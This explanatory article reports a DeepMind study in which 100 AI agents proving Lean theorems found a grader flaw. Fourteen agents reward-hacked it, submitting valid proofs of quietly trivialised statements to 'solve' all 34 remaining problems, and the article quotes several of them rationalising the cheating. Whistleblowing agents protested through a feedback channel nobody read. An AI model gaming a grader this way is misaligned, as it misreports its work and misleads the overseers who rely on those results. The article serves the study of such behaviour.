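# The DeepMind study in which AI agents cheated and other agents reported them

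## What was the experiment?

In September 2026 researchers at Google DeepMind described a group of 100 AI agents that worked together on 71 mathematical problems. One agent found a flaw in the program that graded the proofs, others copied its trick, and within 27 minutes the group had used sham proofs to "solve" all 34 remaining problems. About a quarter of the agents refused to join in and protested by warning their peers, complaining to the organisers or stopping work. Nobody had told them to protest, and their protests did not stop the cheating.

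Davide Paglieri led the work with five DeepMind colleagues. Their paper, *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, came out on 3 September 2026. DeepMind published no blog post to go with it, according to the technology news site tbreak. The details of the run below, and any quotations from the paper or the agents' instructions, come from published reports of the paper, not the paper itself. The fullest reports are tbreak's article, The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, and Jack Clark's summary in *Import AI 472*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research.

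### Agents, Lean and grading

A language model produces text in response to text. An agent is a language model that uses tools to work on a task by itself over many steps. Ordinary software passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the results to the model, and repeats this until the model finishes or time runs out. In the DeepMind run, an agent could write a proof, test it in its own isolated workspace, read the error messages and try again. It could also keep notes in a research journal.

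The agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. Leonardo de Moura released Lean in 2013. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean appeals to mathematicians because it eases a "trust bottleneck": no researcher can personally verify every result that new work depends on, so people rely on authors and journals they already know. In 2021 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked Lean's users to check a complicated new proof, and they confirmed it.

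To use Lean, a mathematician writes the statement of a theorem in code, followed by its proof, also in code. For example, one might state the theorem that there are infinitely many prime numbers as "for every number n there is a prime number larger than n", and the proof would have to show, step by step, how to get from any n to such a prime. A small program called the kernel then accepts or rejects the proof. According to Lean's reference manual, the kernel "does nothing other than check proof terms". If a single step does not follow from the definitions, the axioms and the theorems already proved, the kernel rejects the whole proof, whoever wrote it and however convincing it looks. This is a large part of Lean's appeal for AI research, because language models are prone to write fluent arguments with a hole somewhere in the middle.

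The DeepMind team used an autograder, a program that accepts or rejects submissions without a person reading them, to judge everything the 100 agents submitted.

Automatic grading usually carries some risk of reward hacking, which means earning a passing score through a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. If a call centre pays its staff by the number of calls they close, some will eventually hang up on difficult callers to raise their count. AI models do similar things. NIST, the US standards agency, found that when OpenAI's model o3 was asked to fix a bug in a software library, it sometimes looked up a newer version of the library that already contained the fix.

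DeepMind had seen a milder form of this in Aletheia, one of its earlier systems for mathematics. Aletheia's developers, quoted by InfoQ (2026), reported that when a question was ambiguous, the system tended to interpret it in the way "that is easiest to answer", and they linked this tendency to reward hacking. The mathematicians who had written those questions designed their next set to be fully formal. A statement in a formal language like Lean has one precise meaning, so a model should not be able to choose an easier interpretation.

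### The set-up

Paglieri's team wanted to see how a large group of agents collaborates. They weren't setting out to test cheating, so The Next Web describes the paper as a case study rather than a benchmark. Collaboration between agents has practical uses. On 31 August 2026, three days before the paper came out, Google (2026) reported that teams of agents on Antigravity, its platform for running them, had solved seven open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The agents in those teams criticise and revise one another's work over hours or days. DeepMind's 100 agents also ran on Antigravity, but with an older model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

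All 100 agents had the same core instructions and the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model responds. They differed in persona, the character and specialism that the researchers randomly assigned to each agent in its instructions. Le Fil IA's *Des agents IA dénoncent leurs collègues tricheurs* (2026), a machine-written French digest of an *MIT Technology Review* article, gives the specialisms as number theory, combinatorics, analysis and algebra. The instructions presented the agents as peers at a scientific conference and told them to work together.

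The 71 problems came from Formal Conjectures, a public collection of mathematical statements in Lean that researchers at Google DeepMind maintain with outside contributors. The collection now has 7,559 statements, according to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper that describes it. Of these, 1,642 are open conjectures and 2,923 are research results that have been proved on paper, though often not yet in Lean. The rest are supporting items, from trivial sanity checks to textbook theorems. Each entry consists of a statement and a placeholder that the solver must replace with a proof.

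The problems DeepMind selected ranged from simple exercises through hard classical theorems to unsolved conjectures. According to tbreak, one of the open questions was whether every Fermat number is square-free, meaning not divisible by the square of any prime. Fermat numbers have the form 2^(2^n) + 1 and begin 3, 5, 17, 257.

*Formal Conjectures* gives a rough idea of how many problems the agents could have been expected to solve honestly, though its results are for different selections of problems. With one attempt at each problem and no tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro proved about 22% of a fixed set of 100 statements that were not open. AlphaProof Nexus, a DeepMind system that runs the same model in a loop with feedback from Lean and help from a specialised prover, proved 66%. In runs on modest budgets, neither solved any of a companion set of 100 open conjectures. Seventeen of those conjectures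 have since moved to the solved list, three of them because it turned out that somebody had settled them earlier. A group of agents with tools might therefore solve a good share of the 71 problems in a short time, but solving all of them, including the open conjectures, would have been astonishing.

The agents could post findings, questions and solutions on a bulletin board that the whole group could read. They could also send each other private direct messages.

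No agent decided what went into the shared library. Whenever the autograder accepted a submission, the platform copied the source file into the library, where every agent could open and study it. An agent stuck on one problem might find the technique it needed in a solution to another, roughly as mathematicians do with published papers. The autograder was the only check on these submissions, so the library could be no more reliable than the autograder.

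Agents also had a private feedback channel to someone outside the group, where they could report what Clark quotes as "bugs or grievances". They believed it went to the organisers, but nobody read it during the run.

The agents were asked to collaborate, but one rule gave them a reason not to. The Next Web reports that the first accepted submission locked a problem permanently and earned its sender the credit. An agent that posted a half-finished idea might therefore help a peer beat it, and an agent that worked slowly could lose a problem it had nearly solved. Human mathematicians face the same tension, but rarely at a pace of dozens of problems an hour.

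Every agent's instructions also banned cheating. They said "Your proofs must be mathematically genuine" and warned that the system would detect any attempt to get around verification and that the submission would be "rejected with zero credit". The system relied only on the autograder to detect cheating, so it would miss any trick the autograder failed to recognise. The threatened penalty was also mild, since an agent caught cheating would lose only that submission, as far as the published wording goes.

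### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Lean is built to make false proofs impossible, but agents can still cheat in it. In the reference manual, Lean's developers distinguish between whether a theorem has a valid proof and what the theorem's statement means. Lean's kernel checks the proof, but it can't check that the statement means what was intended, because the intended meaning is in a textbook or in somebody's head and not in the file.

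In the primes example, the person typing the statement might leave out the word "prime", so that it reads "for every number n there is a number larger than n". This is true, since n + 1 is always larger, and the kernel will accept a one-line proof of it. Lean would have worked correctly, but anyone who took the result as a proof that there are infinitely many primes would be mistaken. People must therefore decide whether a theorem is the one they asked for. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, makes the related point in the Simons Foundation's article that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, but people must decide whether a theorem is worth having.

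Even careful people acting in good faith often write Lean statements that don't faithfully express the intended mathematics. The maintainers of the Formal Conjectures collection have corrected 291 such statements, even though reviewers with expertise in Lean and in the relevant field look at every contribution. When they audited one of their frozen sets of 100 statements after its release, they found at least 14 unfaithful ones. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were still at least as hard as the intended problems, four were impossible to prove as written, and three made a weaker claim than intended. Sometimes the fault lies in the original question. Repeated attempts to write problem 978 from the standard catalogue of Paul Erdős's problems in Lean showed that the question needed several extra conditions before it made proper sense. According to *Formal Conjectures*, this is why a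 person inspects any result on an open conjecture by hand before anyone counts it as a discovery.

Those are all accidents. Lean's developers treat deliberate deception as a separate problem, and they group AI-generated proofs that no person has reviewed with potentially malicious ones. For such proofs they recommend a stricter tool called comparator. Someone the user trusts first writes the intended statements in a separate file. Comparator then checks that the submission proves those same statements, with the same underlying definitions, and it can also run the proof through several independently written kernels. The developers consider this necessary only when the risk is high, such as in proof competitions with large rewards or with "unaligned AI". The Formal Conjectures maintainers use comparator and a similar tool, SafeVerify, alongside the kernel when they evaluate AI systems. Both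 tools date from 2025, so the weakness was already known and tools to address it were available.

DeepMind's autograder was less thorough. According to tbreak, it searched each file for forbidden keywords, compared the parts that agents were not supposed to edit with the original template, and confirmed that the file compiled in Lean without errors. These checks are reasonable protection against unfinished proofs and clumsy shortcuts, but they do not establish what the theorem claims. The cheating agents exploited this by leaving a theorem's wording unchanged while making it mean something trivial. Lean correctly confirmed the trivial statement, the autograder recorded a hard problem as solved, and the platform copied the file into the shared library, where the other agents went to learn how to write proofs.

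## How did the cheating start and spread?

The run began at 11:18 UTC, and for the first 57 minutes the agents did honest mathematics. By 12:15 they had correctly solved 37 of the 71 problems, or 52%. Then an agent called prover-theta discovered the flaw in the autograder. Within 27 minutes the autograder had accepted a solution to each of the 34 remaining problems. (The Next Web gives the finishing time as 12:43, which would make it 28.)

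### The discovery

Prover-theta doesn't seem to have set out to cheat. According to The Next Web, it first ran into an ordinary bug: the autograder misread one of its answers, so the check failed. The agent found another way to submit the answer, and tbreak reports that it recorded this workaround as an "elegant_answer_hack". Programmers call any quick fix a hack, so the name doesn't necessarily imply cheating. So far prover-theta had done little more than work around a bug.

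After getting around one fault, prover-theta noticed a larger one. Agents could change what a statement meant without the autograder detecting it. Prover-theta logged this in its own memory as a breakthrough to preserve for future runs.

The second discovery was far more powerful than the first because it worked on almost any problem. A real proof about prime numbers may contain an idea that helps with a few other problems about them. An agent that can make a statement trivial doesn't need a mathematical idea, whether the original problem was a textbook exercise or an unsolved conjecture.

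### The pace

Before the discovery, the group solved a problem every 92 seconds on average. Afterwards it "solved" one every 48 seconds, nearly twice as fast.

The change is more striking than those two figures suggest, because the later problems were harder. The set ranged from simple exercises to open conjectures. After almost an hour, the 100 agents had presumably solved most of the easy problems, and the 34 that were left must have included nearly all the open conjectures. An honest group would have slowed down at this point, and might well have stopped making progress. Anyone watching the tally could have suspected that something was wrong without reading the proofs.

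The difference in agent time is even larger. In the first 57 minutes, 100 agents worked for a combined 95 hours, or about two and a half hours per problem solved, including dead ends and work on problems they hadn't yet finished. Only 14 agents cheated. Even if all 14 had done nothing else from 12:15 onwards, they would have spent a combined six hours or so on 34 sham proofs, or about 11 minutes per proof. Some started later, so the true figure is probably lower.

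### From the library to the messages

The trick could spread without prover-theta telling anyone about it, because the platform put every dishonest submission that the autograder passed into the shared library alongside the real proofs.

Agents searched the library for proof techniques. Some found sham proofs instead and worked out the method behind them. The Next Web reports that these agents then saved the method in their own reference files to reuse on the next problem. Each time one of them used it successfully, the platform added another example to the library.

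At 12:15 the library held 37 solutions, all of them genuine. By the end it held 71, of which 34, or 48%, were fake. An agent with a hard problem was even more likely to come across a fake than that share suggests, because it would naturally look at how other agents had solved hard problems, and the only accepted solutions to the hardest ones were fake.

Agents later spread the exploit through messages to each other. Clark quotes the paper as saying that it moved first through the library and then from peer to peer, and tbreak reports that the exploiters shared templates. An agent that received a template could use the method without working it out from another agent's file.

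An accepted cheat in the library was also evidence that at least one agent had tried the trick and got away with it. Without that evidence, agents had reason to doubt a message claiming that the trick worked, since the message might be wrong and their instructions warned them that the system would detect cheating. Later experiments suggest that such examples strongly influence agents. In a study of coding agents by Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School, described in Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026), 94% of agents broke the rules after seeing a colleague's accepted shortcut, compared with 4% of those that saw only legitimate work.

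### Four groups

Paglieri's team sorted the 100 agents into four groups by how they behaved once knowledge of the flaw was spreading. With 100 agents, the percentages are also the numbers of agents.

| Group | Agents | What they did | Share of the 38 not classed as unaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9 | Used the flaw readily | 24% |
| Converts | 5 | Hesitated or worked honestly at first, then cheated | 13% |
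| Whistleblowers | 24 | Refused to cheat and warned, complained or boycotted | 63% |
| Unaware solvers | 62 | Kept working and never noticed the flaw | – |

The unaware solvers were by far the largest group. They kept working on hard proofs until no problems were left to prove. The paper attributes their ignorance to the speed of the exploiters, which is plausible because an agent in the middle of a long proof could easily go 27 minutes without opening the library.

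The Next Web's headline correctly gives the share of cheats as 14%, since nine exploiters and five converts make 14 agents out of 100. Most of the other 86 never faced the temptation to cheat, so the figure does not mean that 86% resisted it. If a faulty cash machine paid out double in a village of 100 people, 14 might keep the extra money, 24 might report the fault, and 62 might never hear about it. The 62 would deserve no credit for honesty, and only the behavior of the 38 who knew would show how people act when they can take the money.

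Of the 38 agents that the researchers didn't class as unaware, 24 objected (63%) and 14 cheated (37%).

More than a third of the agents that knew about the flaw used it, although their instructions explicitly banned cheating. This is worse than the headline figure of 14% suggests. A company that read that figure and expected six in seven of its agents to behave well could see more of them cheat once all of them had learned of a flaw. But among the agents that had a choice, objecting was the most common response by a clear margin, and the headline figure of 24% for whistleblowing makes it sound rarer than it was.

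Nine of the 38 (about 24%) cheated readily. The other 29 held back at first, but the pressures of the run later led five of them to cheat, which raised the share to 37%.

The exact percentages are uncertain. The four groups don't include agents that noticed the flaw, left it alone and told nobody. If there were any and the researchers counted them as unaware, the share of cheats among agents that knew was below 37%. The sample of 38 is also small. Even if those agents had chosen independently, the split would be compatible with an underlying cheating rate of about 23% to 53%, and they didn't, because they could read one another's files and messages. The other 62 might have divided differently if they had known about the flaw. Both tbreak and The Next Web report that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, so it wasn't a freak result, but the times given here are for what tbreak calls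 the "first documented run".

The number of cheats also depended on the number of problems. The run had 34 problems left to steal, or two or three for each of the 14 agents. If the list had been longer, more of the unaware solvers would have had time to stumble on the flaw, and some would presumably have joined one side or the other. The exploiters might have finished a shorter list before anyone had time to convert. A single determined cheat could in principle have taken every problem, because the first accepted submission locked a problem for good.

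### Why five agents changed their minds

The agents that converted to cheating are the most informative of the cheats because they left a record of their reasons. tbreak names three of them and quotes those reasons.

The first, prover-mu, initially took seriously the warning that a cheat would be "rejected with zero credit". Then it saw in the library that its peers' fake proofs had passed, and it wrote that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". This was sound reasoning about the autograder. According to the instructions, the system would detect any cheating, and every accepted cheat was evidence against that. But the instructions also required proofs to be genuine, whether or not anyone enforced the rule, and prover-mu acted as if the rule no longer applied once the threat had failed.

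Twenty-four agents could have used the same flaw and didn't, so The Next Web goes too far when it concludes from cases like this that the instruction not to cheat "failed entirely". Some of them may have refused because of the instruction, though this run alone can't show how many would have refused without it.

Another agent that turned to cheating, prover-zeta, logged an "ethical dilemma" and then cheated faster as fewer open problems remained. The Next Web quotes an agent it doesn't name in a similar position: "I need to accelerate my cheating speed now!" This agent called what it was doing cheating, so it knew that its method wasn't legitimate, and it worried that others were cheating faster.

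Prover-nu is perhaps the easiest of the cheating agents to sympathise with. It knew about the cheats and tried to beat them "with math alone". But it kept losing, because a peer would lock a problem with a fake proof while prover-nu was still working on a real one, and eventually it started cheating too. Its chances had never been good. If the autograder accepted the last 34 solutions at a steady rate, an agent that picked one of those problems at 12:15 had on average less than 14 minutes before another agent locked it.

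Suppose that solving a problem earns one unit of credit. An honest agent earns it with probability p, the chance that it finishes a real proof before anyone else locks the problem. If we ignore the chance that another cheating agent gets there first, a cheating agent earns it with probability 1 − q, where q is the chance that the autograder catches the fake. The threatened penalty doesn't change this comparison, because a cheating agent that fails gets nothing, the same as an honest agent that loses the race. Cheating therefore earns more credit on average whenever 1 − q is greater than p.

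As an invented example, an agent at noon might have given itself a 30% chance of finishing a proof in time and the autograder a 95% chance of catching a fake. Honest work would then have been worth 0.30 and cheating 0.05. Half an hour later, with a library full of accepted cheats and problems disappearing every minute, the same agent might have put both chances at 5%, making honest work worth 0.05 and cheating 0.95. Prover-mu learned from the library that fakes were unlikely to be caught, and prover-nu learned from losing that it was also unlikely to finish an honest proof in time. A harsher penalty would hardly have helped by then, since the agents didn't expect to be punished.

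The Next Web says that the design of the run made the converts' choice "rational". It was rational for an agent that cared only about credit, but the whistleblowers faced the same odds and turned the credit down.

At least two of the 14 agents that cheated also reported the flaw they had used. According to Clark, prover-zeta and another convert, prover-iota, submitted technical reports that described the flaw and proposed fixes.

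## What did the whistleblowers do, and why did it fail?

Twenty-four agents objected to the cheating, and published accounts describe three of them in detail. Prover-beta, prover-rho and prover-phi all concluded that the new proofs in the library were fake, but they protested in different ways and asked for different remedies.

### Three objectors

Prover-beta audited the shared library and worked out what the cheats had done. According to The Next Web, it privately told three other agents that they had all been "swindled" and that the accepted proofs were impossible to understand because "there is no math!" Honest agents had apparently been trying to learn from the sham proofs, so the cheating was wasting their time as well as taking their problems.

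Prover-beta also filed formal bug reports to demand that the organisers disqualify the cheats. It then went on strike and, according to Clark, wrote in its research journal that it would prove nothing more until the run had regained its integrity.

Before complaining about the flaw, Prover-rho built a test file in its own workspace and confirmed that Lean would accept the trick. It chose not to submit a fake. It then announced on the public bulletin board that it had found the exploit and had reported it to the organisers, adding, "This conference is a sham!" Its bug report named the method. Prover-rho then saved a description of the flaw in its memory and quit. Prover-theta, which discovered the flaw, had also saved it in memory. Later agents that read either note could use it to cheat as well as to recognise cheating.

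Prover-phi noticed that the accepted proofs were mathematically absurd. Some must have been easy to spot, because the 34 problems included the Jacobian conjecture, a famous question from 1939 about when polynomial maps can be reversed, and the sham proofs were often a single line of code, according to Le Fil IA. Prover-phi suspected that the organisers had planted the open problems "to test for exploitation and alignment" (alignment means that an AI system behaves as its developers intend). The Next Web says that it "guessed correctly", but also reports that nobody set out to test whether agents would cheat, so the guess seems to have been wrong. Prover-phi then demanded that the organisers strip the cheats of their credit and reopen the problems.

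Other whistleblowers broadcast instructions not to cheat. Some publicly threatened the cheats with disqualification, a penalty that no agent had the power to impose.

### What each action could have achieved

| Action | Examples | What it could have achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | Prover-beta audited the library; prover-rho tested the flaw | Evidence that the accepted proofs were fake |
| Private warning | Prover-beta messaged three peers | Three agents that no longer trusted or copied the fakes |
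| Public warning | Prover-rho posted on the bulletin board | A whole group that knew about the fraud, and perhaps fewer converts |
| Complaint | Prover-beta demanded disqualifications; prover-phi asked for the problems back | Action by the organisers, the only people who could reverse the results |
| Refusal | Prover-beta stopped proving; prover-rho quit | Fewer cheats, and pressure on the organisers if they noticed |
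| Proposed repair | Prover-beta, prover-rho and prover-omicron described fixes | An autograder that rejected the trick from every agent |

The proposed repairs were the most promising of these, because a better autograder would have stopped all the cheats at once without having to identify or persuade any of them. tbreak describes two of the proposals. One was for the autograder to analyse the structure of the code instead of just searching for forbidden words, and the other was for it to check that each proof matched the original statement. The agents had diagnosed the weakness correctly. Lean's developers recommend a stricter tool, comparator, for proofs from untrusted sources, and it does essentially the second check.

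Prover-rho's warning on the public board risked helping other agents cheat, because it named the technique in a couple of words, which was enough to tell a wavering agent where to look. People who find security flaws in software usually avoid this risk by telling the developer privately and waiting for a fix before they publish. Prover-rho did tell the organisers, but nobody was reading the reports, so the flaw could not be fixed first.

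Prover-zeta and prover-iota, the two converts that reported the flaw, proposed fixes just as prover-beta and prover-rho did, so anyone reading only the feedback channel might have taken all four for honest agents. The published accounts do not say whether the two converts reported the flaw before or after they began to cheat. An agent that reported first and saw nothing happen had one more reason to think that nobody was enforcing the rules, while one that cheated first might have been trying to stop its rivals from using the flaw, or to look cooperative in case somebody checked. The reports were useful to the organisers either way, because a cheating agent can still describe a flaw accurately, but reporting a flaw is poor evidence that an agent has behaved well.

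### Why the protests didn't stop the cheating

The agents sent all their complaints and proposed repairs to the private feedback channel, which the researchers read only after the run. According to Le Fil IA's summary of the account Paglieri gave *MIT Technology Review*, "virtuous" agents spotted the fraud, alerted their peers and even repurposed a tool for bug reports to reach their human supervisors. This may overstate the agents' ingenuity, because the channel was meant for grievances as well as bugs.

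The honest agents could not undo the cheating themselves either. *Google descubre que su IA hace trampa al intentar resolver problemas matemáticos* (Miranda, 2026) reports that they had no way to delete fraudulent results from the library or dispute another agent's claim to a problem. Each accepted cheat locked a problem, earned the cheating agent credit and gave other agents an example to copy. A full remedy required deleting the file, taking away the credit and reopening the problem, and the agents could do none of these. Someone would also have had to repair the autograder before reopening the problem, or agents could have cheated on it again.

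The whistleblowers also could not punish cheating. Among human mathematicians, a public accusation of fraud can end a career, because colleagues remember it when they hire, review papers or choose collaborators. The DeepMind run lasted about 84 minutes, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that an agent lost credit, tools or access to problems when its peers denounced it. A cheating agent could therefore ignore the accusations on the board and continue.

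The boycott may even have helped the cheats slightly, because each agent that stopped proving left one fewer honest competitor for the remaining problems. It also put no pressure on the organisers, who weren't watching, whereas a strike normally works because the employer needs the work and notices when it stops. But the boycott probably made little difference to how many problems the cheats took. In the honest first phase, the group spent about two and a half hours of agent time on each problem it solved. Between the discovery of the flaw and the end, the 24 whistleblowers had a combined total of less than 11 hours of agent time, enough for about four problems at the earlier rate. The remaining problems were harder, so even if every whistleblower had kept working, the cheats would still have taken nearly all of them.

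### The researchers' diagnosis

Paglieri's team called this "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity", as quoted by tbreak. They mean that many of the agents understood the rule against cheating and tried to defend it, but the platform gave them no effective way to do so.

The argument draws on Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as pastures and fisheries. The agents' library was such a resource, because every agent benefited from reliable proofs in it and each fake proof made it less useful to the others. On this view, a group needs ways to settle disputes and enforce rules, as well as members who know the rules.

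The researchers reject the idea that the autograder just needed fixing. According to The Next Web, they argue that patching graders becomes a game of cat and mouse in which the cheats are faster and more persistent. That worry is reasonable for future flaws but less convincing for this one, because Comparator was available before the run and the whistleblowers themselves asked for a similar check. Mathematics in Lean is unusually easy to protect this way because the organisers can write down the exact statement they want proved. No comparable check exists for a task such as writing a market analysis, so the case for relying on other safeguards is much stronger there.

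The diagnosis also implies that working institutions would have made the protests effective. Whether that is true depends on how quickly somebody could have responded and whether the other agents were listening.

### Would a working channel have been fast enough?

After the discovery, the autograder accepted about five fakes every four minutes. If the first complaint had arrived ten minutes after the discovery, the cheats would already have taken about 13 of the 34 problems, assuming a steady pace. If the complaint had automatically paused the autograder, the other 21 would have been saved. If a person had needed ten more minutes to read the complaint, check a few proofs and suspend grading, only nine would have been left, and if that had taken 17 minutes, none would have been.

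The cheating probably started slowly, with one agent, and accelerated as others copied the trick, so a prompt response would have saved more problems than these figures suggest. But the published accounts don't say when the first complaint arrived, and prover-rho's may have come very late. It said in its public post that all the problems had already been solved with the trick, and that it had already reported the flaw. If it meant this literally, it posted at the end of the 27 minutes, when a pause would have been too late to save any problems. It may have reported the flaw to the organisers only slightly earlier.

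A late response could still have undone most of the damage. The library held only genuine proofs at 12:15, so the organisers could have restored it to that state, cancelled the credit for the 34 fakes and reopened the problems, roughly as prover-phi requested. The unaware solvers could then have continued their half-finished proofs. As long as the agents were still running, this would have worked almost as well an hour after the fraud as a minute after it. Speed would matter much more where agents take actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending payments or deleting data.

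Restoring the library would not have been enough, because the cheating agents had saved the method in their own files. Even a visible rejection might not have deterred them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that most coding agents copied a teammate's cheat even when the shared record labelled it as rejected. In another of the paper's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected almost every cheat, yet 59 of 172 agents (34%) still broke the rules, Newsroom America reports. Vaid concludes that catching a cheat is not enough once other agents have seen it.

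This is a serious problem for a complaints procedure that deals with fakes one at a time. The organisers could have disqualified prover-theta's first sham proof and still faced a dozen imitators. Imitation matters less if the complaint gets the autograder repaired. Agents might keep trying the trick, as Vaid's results suggest, but each attempt would fail and other agents could still work on the problem. So a reporting channel that someone read would probably have saved the run only if that person had acted on the technical reports as well as the demands for punishment.

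### Did the other agents hear the warnings?

The warnings didn't get through to most of the agents. Prover-beta sent private messages to three of the 100 agents. Any agent could read the bulletin board, but it had to stop work to do so. The researchers classed 62 agents as unaware of the flaw, which those agents would have known about if they had read and understood a warning while they were working.

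The warnings do seem to have influenced some of the agents that saw them. *Agenti umělé inteligence udali své podvádějící kolegy* (Pepik Hipik and Knižní kočka, 2026), an AI-assisted Czech summary of the *MIT Technology Review* article, reports that after the first public warning, resistance spread as fast as the cheating had, but it gives no figures. If prover-rho's post was that first warning, as Clark's account suggests, much of the resistance may have arisen after no problems were left. Some of the 24 whistleblowers would then have refused to cheat when they had nothing to gain by it, which would make the group's record of objecting less impressive. Their number can't be determined without the times of the individual protests.

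Earlier and louder warnings might have slowed the cheating. Newsroom America reports that in Vaid's larger experiments, which connected 256 agents in networks, warnings from agents that kept to the rules limited the spread of cheating. If warnings had persuaded half of DeepMind's 14 cheats to stop, the other seven would have needed roughly twice as long to take the same problems, giving honest agents more time to finish their proofs and the organisers more time to notice the cheating.

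But warnings alone could not have protected the problems for long, because a few agents that ignored them could have kept submitting fake proofs until no problems were left. An honest agent that was warned could only stop trusting the library and hurry to submit its own proof. It could not protect a problem it hadn't yet solved.

The researchers defend letting the agents communicate, even though the library and the messages carried the exploit, because the same open channels let honest agents discover the fraud and organise against it. The Next Web takes this to mean that cutting off communication would not have prevented the cheating. That is true of prover-theta, which found the flaw without help, but less clearly true of the others. At the cheats' average pace of about 11 minutes per fake, prover-theta alone would have needed some six hours to take all 34 problems, rather than 27 minutes.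 Closing the library would have slowed the cheating considerably, but it would also have hidden the cheating from the agents that exposed it and deprived everyone of the genuine proofs.

### Did the agents' norms hold up?

The researchers conclude that the agents did not lack "normative capacity", the ability to recognise a rule and try to uphold it. The 24 whistleblowers are good evidence of this ability, but having it didn't guarantee that an agent would follow the rule. Prover-zeta recognised its choice as an ethical dilemma and cheated anyway.

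The lack of working institutions explains well why the protests failed, but only partly why agents cheated in the first place. The lack of penalties helped lead hesitant agents to start cheating. However, nine agents used the flaw readily, while others with the same weights and core instructions refused to use it.

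## Why did copies of one model behave so differently?

The researchers classed 62 of the 100 agents as unaware of the flaw. Of the other 38, 14 cheated and 24 objected. All the agents had the same weights and core instructions, so this difference must have come from their personas, from chance, or from what happened to each of them during the run.

Pepik Hipik and Knižní kočka say it is unclear why particular agents took on the roles they did. At least six explanations are plausible, and several could be true at once.

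| Explanation | What it predicts | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Some specialisms cheat more than others in every run | Give every agent the same persona |
| Chance | One agent, restarted from the same point, sometimes cheats and sometimes objects | Restart a saved copy of an agent many times |
| What the agent read, and when | Agents that see accepted cheats first cheat more, and agents that see a warning first object more | Show every agent the same library |
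| How its own work was going | Agents that are stuck or keep losing problems cheat more | Assign easy and hard problems at random, or stop locking problems |
| Suspicion of being tested | Agents that suspect a test behave differently from those that don't | Leave out the unsolved conjectures, which made prover-phi suspicious |
| Acting out an academic quarrel | A neutral setting produces fewer accusations and strikes | Describe the task without mentioning a conference |

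### Chance

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. Software then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Suppose an agent has just opened a suspicious proof in the library and has a 60% chance of noting "this looks wrong" and a 40% chance of noting "this is a useful technique". The note becomes part of the text the agent continues from, so an agent that wrote the first will probably check the proof, and an agent that wrote the second will probably copy it. After a few dozen such steps, two agents that started with identical text can be doing opposite things.

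Chance alone could have produced a split of this size. If each of the 38 agents had independently had a 37% chance of cheating, an average of 14 would have cheated, and the number would nearly always have been between 8 and 20. The split is therefore not evidence that the cheaters differed from the whistleblowers in any lasting way.

But chance doesn't explain why the probability was near 37% and not near zero. When a model has a strong tendency, its copies agree. If you ask 100 of them for the sum of two and two, all of them will answer four. Either Gemini 3.1 Pro had no strong tendency to cheat or to avoid cheating, or the agents' situations differed enough to make them behave differently.

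To find out whether an agent's behavior came from its persona and history or from chance, the researchers could save a copy of the agent just before it learned of the flaw, with its notes and everything it had read, and restart that copy 100 times. If a copy of prover-beta objected 95 times, its persona or history had largely determined its response beforehand. If the copy cheated 37 times, the original prover-beta may have avoided cheating by chance.

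### Personas

The personas were the only difference the researchers introduced on purpose. Le Fil IA reports that each agent had to play a world-class researcher with a specialism. There is no obvious reason an agent playing a number theorist should be more honest than one playing an algebraist. A specialism might still affect an agent's behaviour indirectly, by leading it to certain problems and therefore to certain files in the library.

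Personas that describe a character can change how much an agent adapts to its peers. *LLM Agents in Interaction* (2024) gave some agents built from one language model a creative personality and others an analytical one, then had them interact. The creative agents adjusted their language to the other group more than the analytical agents did. Personas might therefore also affect how readily an agent copies a peer's trick, but a field of mathematics is a much weaker hint about character than a described personality.

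Paglieri's team could use their existing data to check whether an agent's specialism affected its behaviour. They assigned the personas at random, so they could count the cheats and whistleblowers in each specialism, and a large imbalance would be hard to explain in any other way. But with 38 agents split among four specialisms, each specialism would have only nine or ten agents, and the team would have to combine several runs to detect a modest effect. The published accounts don't include such a count.

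Agents can also develop different behaviour without personas. In *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities* (2024), agents running on the same model moved around a simulated space and sent messages to their neighbours. They started with no personality or memories and came to differ through their interactions. However, each had its own name and position, so they soon received different messages.

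Copies of one model usually stay fairly similar, however. In *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (2026), independent researcher Houssam El Kandoussi put several language models into a shared conversation without assigning them roles, and had two other models record which of six kinds of behaviour each message contained. Members of single-model groups scored 0.85 for similarity, where 1 means an identical mix of behaviours, while members of mixed groups scored 0.56. When El Kandoussi removed the supporting instructions from the prompts, the different models behaved about as similarly as copies of one model. Prompt wording can therefore greatly affect how far agents diverge, which is a good reason to repeat DeepMind's run with identical personas. The DeepMind agents also had reasons to diverge that El Kandoussi's models lacked, because they had credit to win and problems to lose.

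Such a run would be practical. Anthropic has given 45 agents the same prompt, a virtual machine each and a shared forum, and had them look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. It wanted to know how many flaws they would find, but the same setup would also work for studying how agents behave.

### What the agents read and how their work was going

Even agents with identical personas would have had different experiences, because they worked on different problems and opened different files at different times. Prover-theta found the flaw only after the autograder misread one of its answers, and an agent with a different problem might never have had a reason to look.

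The converts provide the best evidence that experience mattered. Prover-mu had the same weights and persona when it obeyed the rule as when it broke it, so neither can fully explain the change. Its situation had changed in the meantime, with more accepted cheats in the library and fewer problems left.

The agents also differed in whether they had earned credit when the cheating began. Only the first accepted submission for a problem earned credit, so at most 37 of the 100 agents could have earned any by 12:15. If the cheats came mainly from agents without credit, that would suggest frustration or competition drove them. It would be just as useful to know whether the whistleblowers had earned credit, since an agent that already had an accepted proof would have less to lose by refusing to cheat.

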